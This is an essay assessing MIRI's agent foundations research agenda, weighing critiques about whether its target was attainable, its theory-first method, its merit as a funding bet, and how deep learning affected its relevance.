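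One objection is that these theories describe ideal reasoners, while real minds are much messier. This casts doubt on whether such a theory would be useful, but not on whether it could be found, since MIRI was looking for a theory of the ideal. Friedenbach made a more fundamental objection in 2014, when he denied that general intelligence approximates any ideal at all. Logical induction is weak evidence against his view, because it supplied an exact ideal for one part of reasoning that had lacked one, though the lack of a theory of counterfactuals is weak evidence for it.

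Another participant pointed out that physics was not in such a bad state before Newton. Aristotle's account of motion works well for ordinary objects moving through air or water, and it is consistent with Newton's theory in those cases. AIXI might be similar, right about agents that stand outside their world and wrong about the rest. That would be encouraging, but we could only know this after somebody had found the better theory.

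Ngo argues that before a theory exists, it is very hard to tell a messy subject from one that we don't yet understand. This is true, but it means that no amount of failure could prove him wrong. The sceptic's claim that there is no theory to find is more testable, since a successful theory would refute it. Ngo could make his own view more testable by saying how many years of work without a theory would change his mind.

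The agenda's lack of success is weak evidence that it was unsound if, as one participant claimed, hardly anybody has seriously tried. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* repeats an estimate of 300 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more in machine learning, and agent foundations was only one part of that small field. Suppose that 100 people working on a sound version of the agenda would succeed at a rate of 5% a year, and that the rate is proportional to the number of people. Eleven years without success would then lower the probability that the target was attainable from 50% to 37% if there were 100 researchers, but only to 49% if there were ten.

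But if the effort was too small for its failure to count against it, it was also unlikely to succeed. On the same figures, a team of ten would have had only about a 5% chance of finding the theory in eleven years, even if there was one to find. Somebody who thinks that agent foundations needed a hundred people should also explain why it was sensible to begin with so few.

The weakest of the four charges against agent foundations is that its target is unattainable. Nobody has shown this, and nobody had good evidence for it in 2013.

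### Theory before experiments

MIRI mostly worked on the agenda by proving theorems about idealised agents. In 2017 Dewey made a more specific version of the 2014 objection that engineers have to experiment as they go. He argued that a formal approach relies on researchers to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. If they instead train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, they have less to foresee. Dewey expected some informative failures before AI became extremely powerful, and thought these could reveal any need for theory. He admitted that other failures might appear only when it was too late.

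The best answer to this is that experiments on today's systems may teach people about the wrong thing. John Wentworth's 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, opens with the story of a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers have been doing much the same.

Theorists also sometimes choose problems because they are easier to study. Soares and Fallenstein put a problem on their list only if researchers could make progress on it immediately, and some of the work that followed gave agents unlimited computing power. Ngo criticises machine-learning theorists for a similar habit. He writes that until recently almost all theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) concerned problems simple enough to set out in a table, because it was easier to prove things about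 them. You could make the same complaint about reflective oracles. A simplified problem is useful if its solution carries over to the real one, which researchers have to check.

People discussing Ngo's retrospective also argued about whether theory or engineering comes first. One noted that steam engines existed for over a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's engine depended on the research of his friend Joseph Black, who had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting any hotter. Even if so, the example gives MIRI little support. As the second participant granted, Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist who works with symbols, and the science also depended on progress with the engines. This history fits what a reader told Soares in 2014, that theory and practice would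 have to develop together.

Kosoy wrote in a reply to Wentworth's postmortem that MIRI had made important progress on agent foundations but missed the chance to do much more. She blames an echo chamber, poor organisation and too little engagement with earlier research, which she attributes to hubris. Yet she calls the agenda's broad goals "load-bearing for any serious approach to AI alignment". She describes those goals as a mathematical theory of agents and tools for understanding agents. She wants theorists to work alongside experimenters who test their hypotheses.

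Kosoy wrote this after MIRI had given up, and she gave no examples, so her charges are hard to check. She said she had mostly not felt comfortable making them while MIRI paid her, although nobody there had pressed her to keep quiet. Still, an observer could have looked into her complaints at the time, for instance by finding out whether the researchers had read the relevant literature, without knowing how the agenda would end. Showing that reading it would have changed the result requires more evidence.

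If Kosoy is right, the failure counts more against MIRI than against the idea, and better organised researchers with the same goals might succeed. Kosoy has her own programme in the field, so this conclusion suits her, but a well-informed person would also reach it if it were true.

Adam Shai, who also disagrees with much of mainstream alignment research, warned that people with philosophically beautiful ideas can easily trick themselves. He thinks the test is what you can do with the ideas. MIRI could have run such a test early on by trying to use one of its theories to explain a fault in an existing AI system, however simple. Failure would not have been conclusive, since Soares believed the systems of the day were too far from general intelligence to be a good guide. That belief was reasonable in 2014 but became harder to defend as the systems improved.

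The method was therefore not plainly unsuitable. But MIRI had few ways to tell whether its theorems were bringing it closer to safe AI, a serious weakness that critics pointed out from the beginning.

### Was it a good bet?

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He must have meant that the possible gain justified the attempt, not that the team was likely to reach its main aim, because he describes MIRI as trying unusual things that each have a small chance of working. He also thinks that MIRI's private estimates of its projects' chances have been well calibrated. This would be good evidence if outsiders could check it, but MIRI hasn't published the estimates.

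Ngo makes a stronger case for the bet. MIRI had understood the risks from advanced AI long before Open Philanthropy took them seriously, and he thinks any reasonable version of hits-based giving would then have funded MIRI "to excess". His argument relies only on what funders could have known in 2016. But recognising a danger and removing it take different skills, so MIRI's foresight was a good reason to listen to its warnings but a weaker reason to expect it to find a theory of agents.

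Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory Ngo counts among the deep insights of the early field, objects to what MIRI meant to do with the theory. He says MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher, which he considers very poor strategy. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited MIRI's description of it from around 2013, his failure to find a clear retraction, and what a former employee had told him. MIRI's 2013 mission statement did include building such an AI "as necessary", but Ngo suspects that Dai overstates how well the plan sums up MIRI's strategy.

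Dai had opposed MIRI's plan to build an AI from as early as 2004, so he did not need hindsight for this. He thinks people are generally bad at strategy and philosophy, and one participant complained that this comes close to an argument against anything. The complaint would be fair if this were his whole case, because he could count every failure as confirmation and every success as luck. Dai answered that he had used his scepticism only to decide where to look, and had then found particular mistakes.

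Ngo's main defence is that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully", because the theory had to come before the AI. But Dai's criticism is most worrying if MIRI had succeeded, or thought it had. A small team might have believed its theory was complete, overlooked a flaw and built an unsafe AI.

Suppose the research has a 5% chance of producing a theory that looks complete. If such a theory is always sound and is worth 100, the research is worth 5 before costs. Now suppose that one such theory in five has a hidden flaw, and that acting on a flawed theory does harm of 300. The research is then worth 5% × (80 − 60), or 1. If one in four has a flaw, the research is worth nothing. So a plan that does little harm if it fails can still be a bad bet, because what looks like success may rest on a flawed theory.

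This would count against agent foundations only if MIRI or somebody else would have acted on the theory without checking it enough. Other safety research can also give people false confidence. And Ngo thinks that researchers who had solved agent foundations would have been much less confused about strategy too, so they might have dropped the plan to build an AI themselves.

A successful theory might also have helped people build more capable AI without making it safer. One participant asked what an insight useful only for safety would look like, and suggested that the theory behind expected utility had plausibly sped up reinforcement learning. Another saw a tension between Ngo's praise for conceptual progress and his complaints about advances in AI's capabilities. Ngo replied that he has some intuitions about why agent foundations would help safety more, but accepted that he still has to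 explain them. A funder who shared this worry in 2013 would have had good reason to value success less.

None of this shows that a small team was a bad investment. Few others were doing the work, salaries were modest by the standards of AI research, and the chance of an important discovery was not negligible. Dewey, who was much more sceptical than Sabien or Ngo, still wanted somebody to fund it. But "slam dunk" is too strong for a project with a doubtful premise, no good way to check its progress and an unclear plan for using the result.

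### What deep learning changed

Many people now judge agent foundations by the success of deep learning. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues from this success against mathematical work on alignment, though it criticizes Christiano's research, not MIRI's. The success of deep learning shows that people can build capable AI without a theory, but it doesn't show that they can make it safe without one. Engineers can tell whether a system has become more capable by trying it out, but MIRI started from the worry that people can't test a system more capable than themselves in this way.

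So deep learning has not refuted the agenda's main claim, but it has made the first advanced AI much more likely to be the kind that Dewey thought HRAD would not describe. He wrote in 2017 that much of his confidence in the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the systems of the time. If you had given that possibility a 50% chance, and the theory a 45% chance of applying in that case and a 5% chance otherwise, your overall estimate that the theory would apply would have been 25%. Learning that advanced AI would be made of neural networks would lower that estimate to 5%, but it would not show that 25% had been a mistake.

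Ngo would reject the 5%. In *What just happened*, he argues that MIRI and Christiano both valued an understanding of intelligence mainly for building a safe AI from scratch. In his view, they overlooked the possibility that companies might build an AI without understanding intelligence, and that researchers might then use such an understanding to align it. This is why Ngo now works on agent foundations. If he is right, deep learning changed where the theory would be applied without making it irrelevant.

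So far this is a hope, and a loose definition of agent foundations could keep it from being proved wrong. A participant who thought that research outside agent foundations could also be fruitful listed some promising theoretical work on AI safety, including multi-agent game theory and the use of causal graphs to define an agent. Ngo replied that he counts both as agent foundations. If the name covers all good mathematical work on agents, the field can hardly become irrelevant. Vindicating the 2014 agenda would require a narrower result, such as using logical induction to explain a fault in a current model. The early contributor sees little connection between the older work and the AIs that companies are now developing.

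MIRI attributes the agenda's failure to a lack of time. This may well be true, but more time would not have helped if the theory could never be applied to the systems that people build. If the agenda was only late, the researchers who have carried on since 2024 should start to explain how real AI systems behave as their theories mature. If it was irrelevant, they may go on proving good theorems that nobody who builds AI can use.
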